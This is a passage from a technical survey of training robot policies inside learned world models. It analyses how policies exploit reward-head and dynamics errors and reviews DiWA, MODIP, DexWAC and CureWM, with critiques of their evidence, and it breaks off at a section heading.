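Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, reports a similar divergence inside a learned world model. In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. DreamerV3 trained the policy in imagined rollouts while the robot continued to gather experience. The ratio column below is calculated from the project page's averages over five runs.

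| Environment steps | Imagined reward | Reward in stored real data | Difference | Ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.098 | 50 | 0.65 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 0.392 | 50 | 0.35 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 0.788 | 67 | 0.22 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 1.182 | 67 | 0.18 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 1.470 | 50 | 0.15 |

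The headline ratio of imagined to real reward, about 50 at 500,000 steps, was already 50 at 100,000 steps, while the difference between the two rewards grew fifteenfold. Evaluation return stayed below 0.05. The ratio is also unstable when real reward is close to zero. At 100,000 steps, moving the real reward up or down by one standard deviation changes the ratio to 33 or 100. In Assemble-Nut, where true success never occurred, the ratio would be undefined. The difference avoids these problems and is the better diagnostic for sparse-reward tasks.

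Both quantities also depend on measuring the two rewards the same way. The stored data include attempts by older versions of the policy, so their average may lag behind what the current policy earns. The two rewards may also be in different units. AntMaze normally gives a reward of at most 1 per step, so an accurate reward head could not average 1.50 per step. If 1.50 is a sum over a 16-step rollout and 0.030 is an average per step, the ratio of per-step averages is only about 3.

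If the reward head had overrated places the robot could reach, new data should have corrected it, yet the difference kept growing. The imagined rollouts may instead have led to states that no real sequence of actions produces, which would be a dynamics error. The published averages are not enough to tell a reward error from a dynamics error. In a version of the maze with dense reward, the difference stayed below 0.05, which fits Khassanov's view that sparse reward is the root cause.

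The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, and it has weaker evidence for its remedies than for the problem. Khassanov proposes to strengthen one of the world model's loss terms when the KL divergence is low, to penalize disagreement within an ensemble of reward heads, and to replay rare rewarded moments more often. These changes would together reduce the gap about 14-fold, according to the project page, which labels the figure "model-predicted" and describes empirical validation as ongoing.

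### KL divergence as an early warning

Khassanov also claims that a collapse in KL divergence precedes exploitation by about 50,000 steps, with a correlation of −0.91. The divergence compares two estimates of the same latent state. The dynamics network forms a distribution $p$ over latent states before the next camera image or sensor reading arrives, and the encoder forms a distribution $q$ after it arrives. Their divergence is

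$$\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_z q(z)\,\ln\frac{q(z)}{p(z)} .$$

If the dynamics network assigns a 50% probability to a cup slipping from the gripper, and the next image shows for certain that the cup stayed in the gripper, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the network had assigned a 90% probability to the cup staying, the divergence would be 0.11 nats.

A low value therefore means that the observation contained little that the model had not predicted, which is normally the aim of training. As Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, DreamerV3 minimizes this divergence but replaces any value below 1 nat with 1 in the loss, so training does not reduce it further. Without that floor, the encoder could make the future easy to predict by discarding information about the observation. Every value in the table after the first is below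 1 nat. A low divergence could also mean that the encoder had discarded information that the reward head needs, and the number alone does not distinguish this from accurate prediction.

The floor is also a problem for the first remedy, which increases the weight of the KL loss once the divergence drops below 0.5 nats. Below 1 nat the loss is constant, so a larger weight has no effect on training. If Khassanov removed the floor, the larger weight would push the divergence even lower.

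The correlation is weak evidence that the divergence is a warning signal, because both quantities drift steadily during training. In the table above, the divergence and the reward difference correlate at −0.86 with no time lag, but the step count alone correlates with the difference at 0.99. The remedies' trigger values also reverse the claimed order. By interpolation between the rows, the difference rises past its trigger of 0.1 just after 100,000 steps, and the divergence falls below its trigger of 0.5 at about 150,000. A fairer test would check whether the divergence stays high in the dense-reward maze, where the gap hardly appeared.

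A more basic limitation of the signal in the offline setting is that the divergence cannot be measured along an imagined rollout, because computing $q$ requires a real observation. Once the world model is frozen, policy training does not change its divergence on the recordings, whatever errors the policy learns to exploit.

### Which curves to plot

Another experiment gives a broader reason to distrust warnings computed entirely inside a model. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained a policy in a learned model of a ten-hero battle game and tested it in real games after every update. Real wins repeatedly fell from about 30 in 60 games to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During one such collapse, predicted reward correlated with real wins at only 0.23, and no other signal from inside the model had a correlation stronger than 0.37, positive or negative.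 Kieto did not test KL divergence between latent states.

Predicted scores can also rank policies incorrectly. In the video-game experiment in *World Models*, the agent with the highest average score in the learned game (2,086) scored 193 in the real game, which was worse than random play (210). The agent with the best real score (1,092) scored only 918 in the learned game.

For a manipulation task, three success rates from the same policy and the same starting positions show most of what an engineer needs:

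- the rate that the reward head predicts on imagined rollouts;
- the rate that the reward head predicts on real attempts;
- the true rate on those real attempts, as judged by a person or a reliable sensor.

Comparing them separates dynamics errors from reward errors, as replaying imagined commands on the real arm does. Plotting only imagined reward against real reward, as in the AntMaze study, does not distinguish the two kinds of error.

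*ViTacWorld* (2026) paired each of 600 real robot attempts with an imagined rollout that started from the same first observation and used the same policy. A person judged both by the same criteria. Across 12 combinations of task and policy, the real and imagined success rates correlated at 0.86 but differed by 12.33 percentage points on average. No reward head was involved, so this error is in the predicted outcomes alone. It is large enough to hide a ten-point improvement or make one appear where there is none.

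Such errors may be worst early in training. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predicted videos with simulator outcomes for 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty, again with people judging the videos. A line fitted to the baseline world models' results gives a predicted success rate of 8.7% where true success is zero, but almost no overestimate where true success is close to 100%. The overestimates came from videos in which failed grasps turned into completed tasks.

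A few real trials are enough to refute a confident prediction. If a policy succeeds half the time, as the reward head predicts, it will fail ten trials in a row only about once in a thousand times. Ten failures are much weaker evidence of how low the true rate is, since a policy that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all ten in about 6% of cases. Engineers who use real trials to choose among policies need fresh trials to measure the chosen policy's success rate. Kieto's best-looking early policy won 45% of the games used for selection but 34% of the games set aside for reporting.

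Without these trials, a rising predicted reward is not evidence of learning. Exploitation can also occur while the true success rate rises. In a drawer-opening experiment, real successes and false positives increased together.

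## Success predictors on latent states: DiWA and its successors

DiWA (Chandra et al.) combines fixed recordings, a learned world model, a manipulation task for a tabletop robot arm, and a small classifier on latent states that supplies the reward. The nut-assembly and maze experiments each had only some of these features. DiWA's policies improved substantially in true success rate, but they showed signs of exploitation as soon as a penalty for leaving demonstrated behavior was removed.

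### How DiWA turns demonstrations into a reward

DiWA's simulated experiments use CALVIN, a benchmark in which a robot arm operates a drawer, a sliding door, a light bulb and an LED. The world model learns from six hours of unlabeled "play", about 500,000 recorded steps in which a person steers the arm around the scene without a set task. Each skill, such as opening the drawer, also has 50 expert demonstrations with the successful frames marked.

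The world model compresses the images from two cameras into a latent state of 2,048 numbers. Half of them summarize earlier steps, and the other half describe the current one. The world model stays frozen after training.

Next, a diffusion policy learns to imitate the 50 demonstrations. It starts from noise and refines the noise over 20 steps into a short sequence of commands.

The reward head has two small two-layer networks in series. The first maps a latent state to an embedding, and the second converts the embedding into a probability of success. Chandra and colleagues use every successful frame as a positive example and a random 15% of the remaining frames as negatives. Training combines cross-entropy with a contrastive loss, which moves the embeddings of matching examples closer together and those of other examples further apart.

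During imagined rollouts, the reward for a command is the predicted probability of success in the latent state that follows it:

$$\hat r_t = C(\hat z_{t+1}) .$$

Each rollout runs for a fixed number of steps, even if success is predicted earlier. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update, then adjusts the last 10 of the 20 refinement steps. As in Dreamer 4, an imitation penalty keeps the new policy close to a frozen copy of the original.

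### Results in simulation and on a real arm

The table combines the classifier's validation results with the policy's true success rates in the simulator, before and after five million imagined training steps.

| Skill | Precision | Recall | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 0.92 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Close drawer | 0.89 | 0.99 | 59.1% | 92.0% |
| Move slider left | 0.87 | 0.96 | 62.2% | 83.3% |
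| Move slider right | 0.83 | 0.98 | 62.6% | 82.8% |
| Turn on light bulb | 0.89 | 0.96 | 60.6% | 91.9% |
| Turn off light bulb | 0.88 | 0.99 | 35.6% | 77.0% |
| Turn on LED | 0.94 | 1.00 | 48.4% | 86.2% |
| Turn off LED | 0.88 | 0.99 | 55.3% | 82.3% |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.98 | 55.2% | 83.7% |

An online method that started from the same policies and received the simulator's true reward needed about 2.5 million environment steps across the eight skills to match these results. The classifier was therefore accurate enough to be useful. However, its precision on a skill correlated only weakly with that skill's improvement (0.32 over eight skills), and opening the drawer had the second-highest precision but the smallest gain.

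For the real-world experiments, Chandra and colleagues recorded four hours of play on a Franka arm and 50 demonstrations for each of three skills: opening a drawer, closing it and pushing a slider. After about two million imagined steps, the policies succeeded substantially more often on all three. The team measured success rates over 20 attempts per skill and averaged them over three training runs.

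This training used no new robot data, but choosing when to stop it did, because the researchers saved several versions of each policy during training and ran them on the arm. They caution that progress inside the world model does not guarantee progress on the robot. In a second simulated benchmark, LIBERO-90, four kitchen skills improved by 25 to 51 percentage points. The amount of training that avoided model exploitation varied from one to three million steps, and an engineer without access to the real task would not know how many steps to choose.

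### What a precision of 0.89 leaves untested

A ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, trained on the same frames had the same average recall of 0.98 but a precision of only 0.41. Chandra and colleagues attribute the difference to the latent state's temporal structure. They also used the ResNet-18 to label the play recordings with rewards and trained policies on them with conservative Q-learning, an offline method that needs no world model, but every run diverged. They attribute this to false rewards, the small number of successes in the recordings, and errors in the value estimates, but did not test these causes separately.

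The latent classifier's precision of 0.89 is much better, but it depends on which frames were in the validation set, which the paper does not specify. With a recall of 0.98, this precision implies about 12 false positives for every 100 successful frames. If the validation set, like the training set, contained only 15% of the unsuccessful frames, including all of them would raise the number of false positives to about 81 and reduce precision to roughly 0.55.

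A more serious limitation is that the negatives come from expert demonstrations. They show the early part of attempts that later succeeded, like the unfinished clips in the nut-assembly experiment, and include no failed attempts by the policy. The classifier therefore learns to distinguish unfinished tasks from completed ones, but policy training also requires it to recognize when a task has been done incorrectly.

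For example, in every demonstration of opening the drawer, the gripper moves back and the drawer comes with it, so a classifier could get nearly all the labels right from the gripper's position alone. If the policy's gripper slips off the handle and moves back, the drawer stays closed, and no labeled frame shows that combination. The play recordings may well contain such slips. Labeling a few hundred of them as failures would take little work and would test whether the classifier had learned to recognize the drawer or the arm.

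Because training changes the mix of motions, engineers would also have to measure precision again on attempts by the finished policy.

### Imagined success without the imitation penalty

Chandra and colleagues compared imagined success with true success in one experiment, which varied the weight of the imitation penalty. With the weight at zero, the policy succeeded often in imagination but much less often in the actual environment. With the weight at 0.5, it barely improved on the original policy. They settled on values between 0.025 and 0.10, depending on the skill.

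The result at zero is direct evidence that the policy exploited something in the learned system. Chandra and colleagues attribute the result to inaccuracies in the world model, but the experiment cannot distinguish those inaccuracies from errors in the reward head.

Another comparison comes closer to testing the reward head on its own. The researchers trained a second kind of world model, which also received the simulator's exact scene state during training, and fine-tuned policies in it with two rewards. One came from the usual classifier, and the other came from a fixed rule applied to the object positions that a decoder recovered from the latent state. The decoded reward often led to better policies.

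Both versions used the same kind of world model, so the classifier's errors probably reduced performance in those cases. But the comparison does not show whether the errors were false positives or missed successes, or which motions the classifier misjudged. The remedy is also hard to apply on a real table, where exact object positions are rarely available for training.

### Ending a rollout at a predicted success

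*Dream to Remember*, a 2026 paper from an overlapping group of researchers, reuses DiWA's classifiers for CALVIN without retraining them, so their negatives still include no failed policy attempts. The paper does change how the policy can respond to the classifiers' errors.

The diffusion policy stays frozen, and a small steering module chooses its starting noise. Steering can therefore only produce motions that the pretrained policy generates from permitted noise, even if the classifier would score other motions higher. When each skill was trained separately, steering raised average true success from 63.7% to 79.8%, about the same as the 79.2% that DiWA's method reached from the same starting policy.

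Ending a rollout at 0.90 confidence also removes most of the advantage of a false success that is quicker to reach than a real one, although the policy still receives a reward for the first mistake. A rollout lasts at most 36 short command sequences. Suppose the policy can reach a false success after 6 of them and a real one after 20. If the rollout continued, the policy could collect 31 rewards from the false success but only 17 from the real one. If both trigger the early ending, each yields a single reward, and with a discount of 0.999 the two returns are almost the same.

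The two thresholds may create a different problem. The reward rounds up to 1 when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.5, but the rollout ends only when it exceeds 0.90. A state with a probability of 0.7 would therefore receive a reward at every step without ending the rollout. In the example, staying in such a state from the sixth command sequence onward would yield 31 rewards, while reaching a state with a probability above 0.90 would yield one and end the rollout. This follows from the published formulas if no rewards count after a rollout ends. The rise in true success suggests that such states did not dominate training. Using 0.90 for both thresholds would remove the incentive to stay in them.

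The researchers chose not to train a reward model for LIBERO-90, where their world model, A2World, had not been trained on the target tasks. To test the world model, they trained one set of policies to imitate real demonstrations and another to imitate its replays of the same demonstrations. The policies trained on real demonstrations reached 74.9% success, and those trained on replays reached 19.6%. On tasks the world model had been trained on, the two success rates were within a few percentage points of each other.

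They therefore trained the steering module in the benchmark's own simulator with its true success signal, and used the world model only to keep the module from forgetting earlier tasks. They also set the imitation penalty to zero, reasoning that a true reward leaves nothing to exploit. The replay test is a useful check before any offline training, but it tests only the dynamics, so a world model could pass it and still have a reward head that misclassifies failures.

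For the experiments on a real Franka arm, the researchers again trained entirely in imagination. Success on three tasks rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points from a starting level of 50 to 55%. These estimates are rough because each task had only 20 attempts, but they measure true success.

### A success classifier inside a planner

Before executing each command, MODIP, the planner of El Asri and colleagues, evaluates 512 candidate four-command sequences in each of six rounds, about 3,000 in total.

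A search this large is likely to find candidates that the classifier overrates. If the classifier greatly overrated one in a thousand, about three would appear at every step, and the planner would favor them. DiWA's classifier can be misled only by the state that a command leads to, but MODIP's also takes the command as an input, so it could in principle give an unusual command a high score whatever state results.

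Frequent replanning keeps prediction errors from accumulating beyond four steps. It offers less protection against a reward error, because the same error can affect the plan again at the next step. MODIP has two other features that address reward errors.

The planner adds the predicted rewards over four steps to an estimate of all later reward, which is trained on recorded rewards rather than the classifier's predictions. A false positive therefore affects plans only when the misjudged state is at most four steps away. In DiWA, the value network learns from the classifier's scores, so the error spreads to the value estimates of earlier states.

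The other is the online practice after the offline phase, when the share of newly collected data in each training batch rises from 5% to 50%. The simulator's true rewards can then correct the false successes that the planner pursues.

Planning improved true success in a simulated kitchen, where the trained policy completed 77% and 74% of two sets of tasks without the planner, and 94% and 98% with it. On Square, an assembly task, MODIP reached 85%, compared with 62% for the original imitation policy. When a simpler policy replaced the diffusion policy as the source of candidates, the kitchen results fell to 45% and 52% and varied greatly between runs. Candidates close to demonstrated behavior may protect the planner from the classifier's errors, or they may make good plans easier to find.

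El Asri and colleagues do not report the classifier's precision or recall. Their tasks also provide the states of the robot and objects as numbers, so the classifier does not have to recognize a slightly open drawer in a small image.

### Failed attempts among the training labels

*DexWAC* changes the reward head's training data most directly. After learning from 800 demonstrations of eight simulated tasks for robot hands, the policy makes 50 attempts at each task. The world model and reward head then train further on the demonstrations and all 400 attempts, including the failures. Every step of a failed attempt has a target reward of zero. The system remains mostly offline because it collects this batch once and then improves the policy only in imagination.

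The batch provides examples of "done wrong" from the policy itself, but it contains fewer of them when the task is easier. The policy succeeded in 90% of test attempts at picking up a bucket, so 50 attempts would include about five failures. There would be about 42 for a two-handed puzzle that it solved 17% of the time. The failures also come from the policy before optimization, so if it later fails in a new way during training, the reward head has no labeled examples of that failure.

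The reward head scores only the predicted state at the end of each 16-command sequence, so a pose that briefly looks like success partway through receives no reward. Each imagined rollout contains at most two sequences, or 32 commands, which leaves little time for false rewards or prediction errors to accumulate.

The researchers spread the reward over the end of a successful attempt, an idea they took from Lee and colleagues. A frame $k$ steps before success has the target

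$$g_k = \frac{e^{-k^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{48} e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad \sigma = 16 ,$$

provided the attempt is long enough. About a third of the total reward belongs to frames at least 16 steps before completion. The policy therefore earns some reward just for getting close. A hand that approaches correctly and then stalls might collect part of it, unless the failed attempts have taught the reward head to recognize the difference.

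Imagined training raised the average true success rate from 65.5% to 67.75%. The rate rose in all three evaluation runs, but the gain is uncertain because, with 1,200 test attempts per policy, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 percentage points if the attempts were independent. An alternative method left the policy unchanged and used a learned value estimate to choose among 32 proposed command sequences. It reached 66.6% on average but slightly lowered the success rate in one of the three runs.

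The researchers found that further optimization did not reliably help. They suspect that the policy or the value estimate increasingly exploits errors in both prediction and reward, especially when the system picks the best of many proposals. The policy collapsed when they used the original settings of VLA-MBPO, another method for training robot policies in a learned model, and they attribute this to accumulated prediction errors. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not measure the reward head's contribution separately.

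*DexWAC* tested its reward head on 400 attempts by a different policy but measured only recall, the share of the 266 successful endings that the head detected. Scoring the 134 failed attempts in the same way would have given a false-positive rate on real policy failures. *DexWAC* also reports real-robot trials, with 50% success at moving an egg and 100% at separating a cup from a stack, but these used the policy before any training in imagination, so they provide no evidence about exploitation.

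### Which design choices limit exploitation

The four systems differ most in what their reward heads learn from and in how long an imagined error can go unchecked.

| System | Input to the reward head | Failed policy attempts among the labels | Longest imagined rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiWA (Chandra and colleagues) | Next latent state | No | Fixed length, no early ending |
| *Dream to Remember*, CALVIN | Latent state | No | 144 commands, ends above 0.90 confidence |
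| MODIP (El Asri and colleagues) | Latent state and command | Yes, once online practice starts | 4 commands |
| *DexWAC* | Predicted state after 16 commands | Yes, from one batch of attempts | 32 commands |

The imitation penalty has the clearest evidence behind it, because DiWA's experiment compared imagined and true success with and without it. The penalty keeps the policy near motions that the reward head has labels for, but it does not correct the reward head's errors. It also holds back real improvement, and the right weight differs by skill. Steering a frozen policy imposes a similar but stricter restriction.

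Labeled failures are the only choice in the table that can correct the reward head. They should work better than the other choices against false positives that the original policy already produces occasionally, such as a slipped drawer handle scored as a success, but no experiment here compares the same reward head with and without them. Short rollouts mainly limit dynamics errors. They also reduce how much reward a policy can collect from one misjudged state, but the policy can still collect reward from a false success that is close enough to the starting point to reach.

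The experiments on DiWA, MODIP and *DexWAC*, and the main experiments in *Dream to Remember*, do not isolate exploitation of the reward head or identify a particular motion that a latent reward head wrongly scored as success. DiWA's setup has almost everything needed to find such a motion. Researchers could run its classifier on the real failures of the policies trained without the imitation penalty, then watch the highest-scoring failures to see what the arm was doing.

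## Failing motions that a world model predicts as successes: CureWM and its tests

Three studies from 2026 start from particular motions instead of a trained policy. The researchers take commands that should fail, or that did fail on a robot, and check what a world model predicts for them. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) also try to correct the predictions with a method called CureWM.

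None of these studies trains a policy to exploit the errors, so the results show which errors exist but not whether policy training would find them. Most of the models predict camera images and have no reward head. The nearest equivalent is one model's value output, which estimates future success.

### Six ways to spoil a successful motion

To build *MiraBench*, a test suite for robot world models, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful command sequences for a humanoid robot in six ways. Xu and colleagues use the same six types of change with their own settings. On the cup task, the changes would work as follows.

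- Approach overshoot: the arm's commands grow by 30% during the approach, so the hand travels past the cup before the fingers close. In successful recordings, fingers that close at this point nearly always have an object between them. A model can therefore predict the lift from the closing motion alone.
- Contact oscillation: the arm shakes through three cycles around the moment of contact, and the fingers cannot settle into a stable grasp. Good recordings contain some jitter too, so a model may treat the shaking as noise.
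- Insufficient grip: the finger commands drop to half strength partway through, and the cup slides out during the carry. Camera images show force poorly, so the hand looks much as it does in a good grasp.
- Wrist tilt: the wrist turns by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) for most of the motion, so the fingers meet the cup at the wrong angle. The hand still arrives at the right place at the right time, and successful recordings contain no failed grasps at that angle.
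- Premature release: the hand opens in the middle of the carry, and the cup falls. In successful recordings, a lifted cup keeps moving with the hand until it reaches the tray, and a model can simply continue that pattern.
- Carry slip: despite its name, this is a timing error. The finger commands run ahead of the arm commands by a quarter of the episode, so the hand opens too early. Every successful attempt also ends with an opening hand, and only the timing differs.

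These reasons are plausible inferences from what successful recordings contain. Yang and colleagues offer a general version. They propose that a model's probability for a future video $v$, given the first image $o_0$ and the commands $a$, behaves like

$$p(v \mid o_0, a)\;\propto\; p_{\text{prior}}(v \mid o_0)\cdot p_{\text{residual}}(v \mid o_0, a) .$$

The first factor reflects what usually follows from such a scene, and the second reflects how the commands change that. If the scene alone makes success 99 times as likely as failure, and the commands reduce those odds by a factor of ten, the model still predicts success with a probability of about 91%.

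### Missed grasps and overwritten failures

Yang and colleagues define optimism bias as the share of failure-inducing commands for which the model predicts success. They report its complement, failure preservation, on a scale from 0 to 100. For the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, a robot world model, further training on successful demonstrations raised predicted task completion under correct commands from 14% to 92% but lowered failure preservation from 48.7 to 23.1. The larger, 14-billion-parameter version did worse on failure preservation, scoring 12.8 both before and after this training.

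The first of these scores may overstate how well the model predicts failures. A vision-language model compared late frames from two predictions, one for the original commands and one for the altered ones, and counted the prediction as optimistic if the object was in the same place in both. A model that rarely shows the task being completed, even with the original commands, can produce two different videos for reasons unrelated to the failure. The highest score, 87.2, has a similar problem because it comes from Wan 2.1, a general video generator that received a written description of the failure instead of joint commands.

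A more serious weakness is that Yang and colleagues did not execute the altered commands. They assumed that every one of them must fail.

In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead compared predictions with recorded outcomes. They filmed 335 episodes in which robots or human hands picked fruit, hung towels, poured water and pulled drawers. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes failed. They gave seven world models the first image and the recorded motion from episodes that suited each model. In one example, a model predicted that the gripper would pick up fruit that the real gripper missed.

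Every model tested predicted the arm better than the object, generally by a wide margin. Over the first 30 seconds of human-operated episodes on one robot, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for the position of the arm and 45.4 for the position of the object. Another model, IRASim, scored 78.8 and 29.1. Such errors can turn a missed grasp into a predicted success if the model shows the arm following its commands and the object moving as it would have in a good attempt.

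On the same robot, the best model met 72.5% of the physical-outcome criteria over the first 30 seconds and 60.3% over whole episodes of about two minutes. Picking fruit was its weakest task. About a fifth of this robot's training attempts had failed or gone poorly, so including some failures did not solve the problem.

These averages combine successful and failed attempts, so they do not give a rate of false successes. Some predictions also show failure when the robot succeeded. In one example, the predicted arm follows the real one closely, but the drawer stays open in the prediction even though the robot closed it.

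Other work suggests that contact failures are a common weak point for world models. *DexTacWAM* (2026), a model for robot hands with touch sensors, was trained only on successes, and its predictions usually stayed plausible until the first mistake and then deteriorated. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) reports that when contact fails, pretrained world models barely outperform a predictor that assumes a static scene. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), some models whose predicted success rates agreed well with the reference still misrepresented which failures occurred or when.

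### Measuring optimism and discrimination

Most of the simulated tests by Xu and colleagues use Cosmos Policy, a single network that outputs robot commands, predicted images and a value. The target for the value is 0 if the attempt fails and, if it succeeds, the final reward of 1 discounted by the number of steps that remain.

The main test set comes from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten simulated tabletop tasks. The researchers altered 56 successful demonstrations with each of the six changes at five levels of severity and ran all 1,680 altered versions in the simulator. Only 484 failed. Even at the highest severity, carry slip caused only 5 of 56 to fail.

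The assumption in *MiraBench* that altered commands always fail is therefore risky, although its robot and settings were different. If the altered commands are not executed, a correct prediction of success is counted as optimism.

For each failed replay, Xu and colleagues query the model just before the altered commands first differ from the originals. The model receives the same image and instruction twice, once with the original 16 commands and once with the altered ones. Value optimism is the share of failing sequences that receive a value above 0.5. The success-failure value gap compares the two values within each pair:

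$$\Delta_{\text{SF}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i,a_i^{+})-V(x_i,a_i^{-})\right] .$$

Here $x_i$ is the shared starting situation, $a_i^{+}$ the successful commands and $a_i^{-}$ the failing ones. In the published version of Cosmos Policy, the two averages were 0.603 and 0.601, so the model gave successful and failing commands almost the same value.

A successful replay with a value of 0.5 or less is a false alarm. Xu and colleagues call this a false positive because they treat failure as the event to detect. In a reward head, a false positive is the opposite error, a failure predicted as a success.

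### How CureWM repairs the predictions

CureWM changes the training data and leaves the network's design and training objective as they were. It has three steps.

1. The researchers alter successful demonstrations at several levels of severity and keep every command before the alteration unchanged.
2. They execute the altered commands in a simulator or on a robot and record what happens.
3. They continue training the published model on the failures, the replays that still succeeded and the original data.

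For LIBERO, this added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 official records, which already included 300 failed attempts by a policy. Repeating those 300 attempts more often during training left value optimism at 78.3%, so a shortage of failures in general does not explain the problem.

The table compares CureWM with a baseline that continued training on the official data for the same number of steps. The altered demonstrations used in training came only from LIBERO-Goal.

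| Task group | Value optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.003 → 0.282 | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | −0.011 → 0.081 | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.004 → 0.086 | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | −0.001 → 0.003 | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

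The 30.2% comes from the main model, the best of four that the researchers trained separately. The four averaged 38% and ranged from 30% to 43%.

On the LIBERO-Goal replays, these rates imply that precision rose from 0.68 with the baseline to 0.84 with CureWM. The baseline's precision was below the 71% success rate across all replays, so its high values did not help identify successes. If the error rates stayed the same but only one attempt in ten succeeded, CureWM's precision would be 0.19.

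The test is also less independent than its size suggests, because only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations absent from the official training data. On those 53, the baseline's optimism was just 28.3%, compared with 11.3% for CureWM. The 53 failures came from only three demonstrations, so the baseline's lower optimism may reflect the particular tasks.

### Which motions remain deceptive

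The overall improvement hides large differences between the six motions. Each row below covers 280 replays from LIBERO-Goal.

| Motion | Failed replays | AUROC, baseline → CureWM | False alarms, baseline → CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach overshoot | 33 | 0.88 → 0.87 | 14.6% → 19.0% |
| Contact oscillation | 74 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 34.5% → 37.9% |
| Insufficient grip | 122 | 0.45 → 0.86 | 43.7% → 44.3% |
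| Wrist tilt | 103 | 0.41 → 0.72 | 35.0% → 68.4% |
| Premature release | 140 | 0.57 → 0.78 | 42.1% → 42.9% |
| Carry slip | 12 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 27.6% → 29.5% |

The baseline detected overshoot more reliably than the other failures, perhaps because the arm visibly ends up in the wrong place. But the AUROC compares replays from different tasks, so the 33 failures may come from tasks to which the model assigned low values anyway. For the same reason, the scores below 0.5 do not prove that the model assigned higher values because of a weak grip or a tilted wrist.

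CureWM improved on the three failure types with the most examples in its training data, each with more than 50. It did not improve on contact oscillation, which had 32.

Wrist tilt accounts for about 70% of the additional false alarms. After training, the model predicted failure for more than two thirds of the tilted motions that succeeded. It seems to have learned in part that a tilted wrist is bad, rather than when the tilt ruins the grasp.

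The predicted images support this reading, since they improved much less than the value output did. Among 49 wrist-tilt failures, value optimism fell from 93.9% to 24.5%, but the share of predicted images that looked more like the successful outcome than the failed one fell only from 100% to 81.6%. Running the value output on images from the actual executions, as in the test that separates reward errors from dynamics errors, would show how accurate it is without prediction errors.

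The repairs also transferred unevenly to motions missing from the new training data. When the researchers left out premature release, optimism on one set of such failures still fell from 52% to 23%, but optimism on wrist-tilt failures rose from 58% to 70% when that motion was left out. If training led a policy to a seventh kind of failure, repairing the other six might offer little protection against it.

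### Lower optimism without better discrimination

A model that gave every motion a value of 0, like the nut-assembly instruction that always produces 0, would have no optimism but would raise a false alarm for every success.

Xu and colleagues deliberately produced a milder version of this by labeling every altered training replay a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the training failures, optimism fell to 10.3%, better than CureWM's 16.9%. But the average value of successful commands also dropped to 0.147, and the value gap was only 0.062. On the 484 held-out failures, the same model had 57.9% optimism, compared with 30.2% for CureWM, and a value gap of 0.103, compared with 0.282.

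For policy training, the gap matters more than the level, because lowering all values equally does not change which motion training favors.

On LIBERO-10, optimism was only 2.5% before any repair, but this low rate is misleading because the model also predicted failure for nearly every success. Discounting probably explains much of this, because LIBERO-10 tasks are longer. At the model's discount of 0.99 per step, a certain success 69 steps away has a correct value just below 0.5, so a fixed threshold of 0.5 treats it as a failure. However, the threshold does not explain the near-chance AUROC of 0.493.

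### Altered demonstrations or a policy's own failures

Altering successful demonstrations is an efficient way to collect failures in a simulator. Xu and colleagues ran the published policy for 8,000 episodes to collect 238 failures, or about one in 34. Roughly one in every three or four replays of altered demonstrations failed.

A further test compared the two sources, using 140 failures from each. The number of failures per task, the 580 successful replays, the official data and the 7,500 training steps were the same for both sources.

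| Training data | Value optimism | Average value, failing commands | Average value, successful commands | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Fresh policy failures lowered both values almost equally. Altered demonstrations lowered mainly the value of failing commands.

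Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this could happen. If each situation in the data appears with only one set of commands, a predictor that ignores the commands can fit the outcomes as well as one that uses them. This changes when the same situation appears once with successful commands and once with failing ones. A predictor that ignores the commands must then give both the same probability, and its best choice is 0.5. The combined cross-entropy loss for the pair is at least $2\ln 2$, or about 1.39. For a predictor that separates the two by a difference $\Delta$ in log-odds, the lower limit is

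$$2\ln\left(1+e^{-\Delta/2}\right),$$

which is about 0.25 at $\Delta=4$. Training on such pairs therefore rewards attention to the commands. The argument concerns a simplified objective and does not establish what a large network will learn. A demonstration and its altered copy may also reach slightly different states on a real robot even before the alteration.

The comparison also favors altered demonstrations because the 484 test failures came from the same six types of alteration. A test on new policy failures could give a different ranking, and such failures are closer to what a policy would produce while exploiting the model. Xu and colleagues do not claim that policy failures are ineffective in general. The two sources can also complement each other. *WorldGuide* (2026) uses noisy commands and scripted errors to cover coarse mistakes, and partly trained policies to supply failures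 that nearly succeed.

Both sources require running new commands, so CureWM's training is not strictly offline. Having people label imagined rollouts avoids this, but the labels cannot show what the real object would have done.

### The cup task on a real arm

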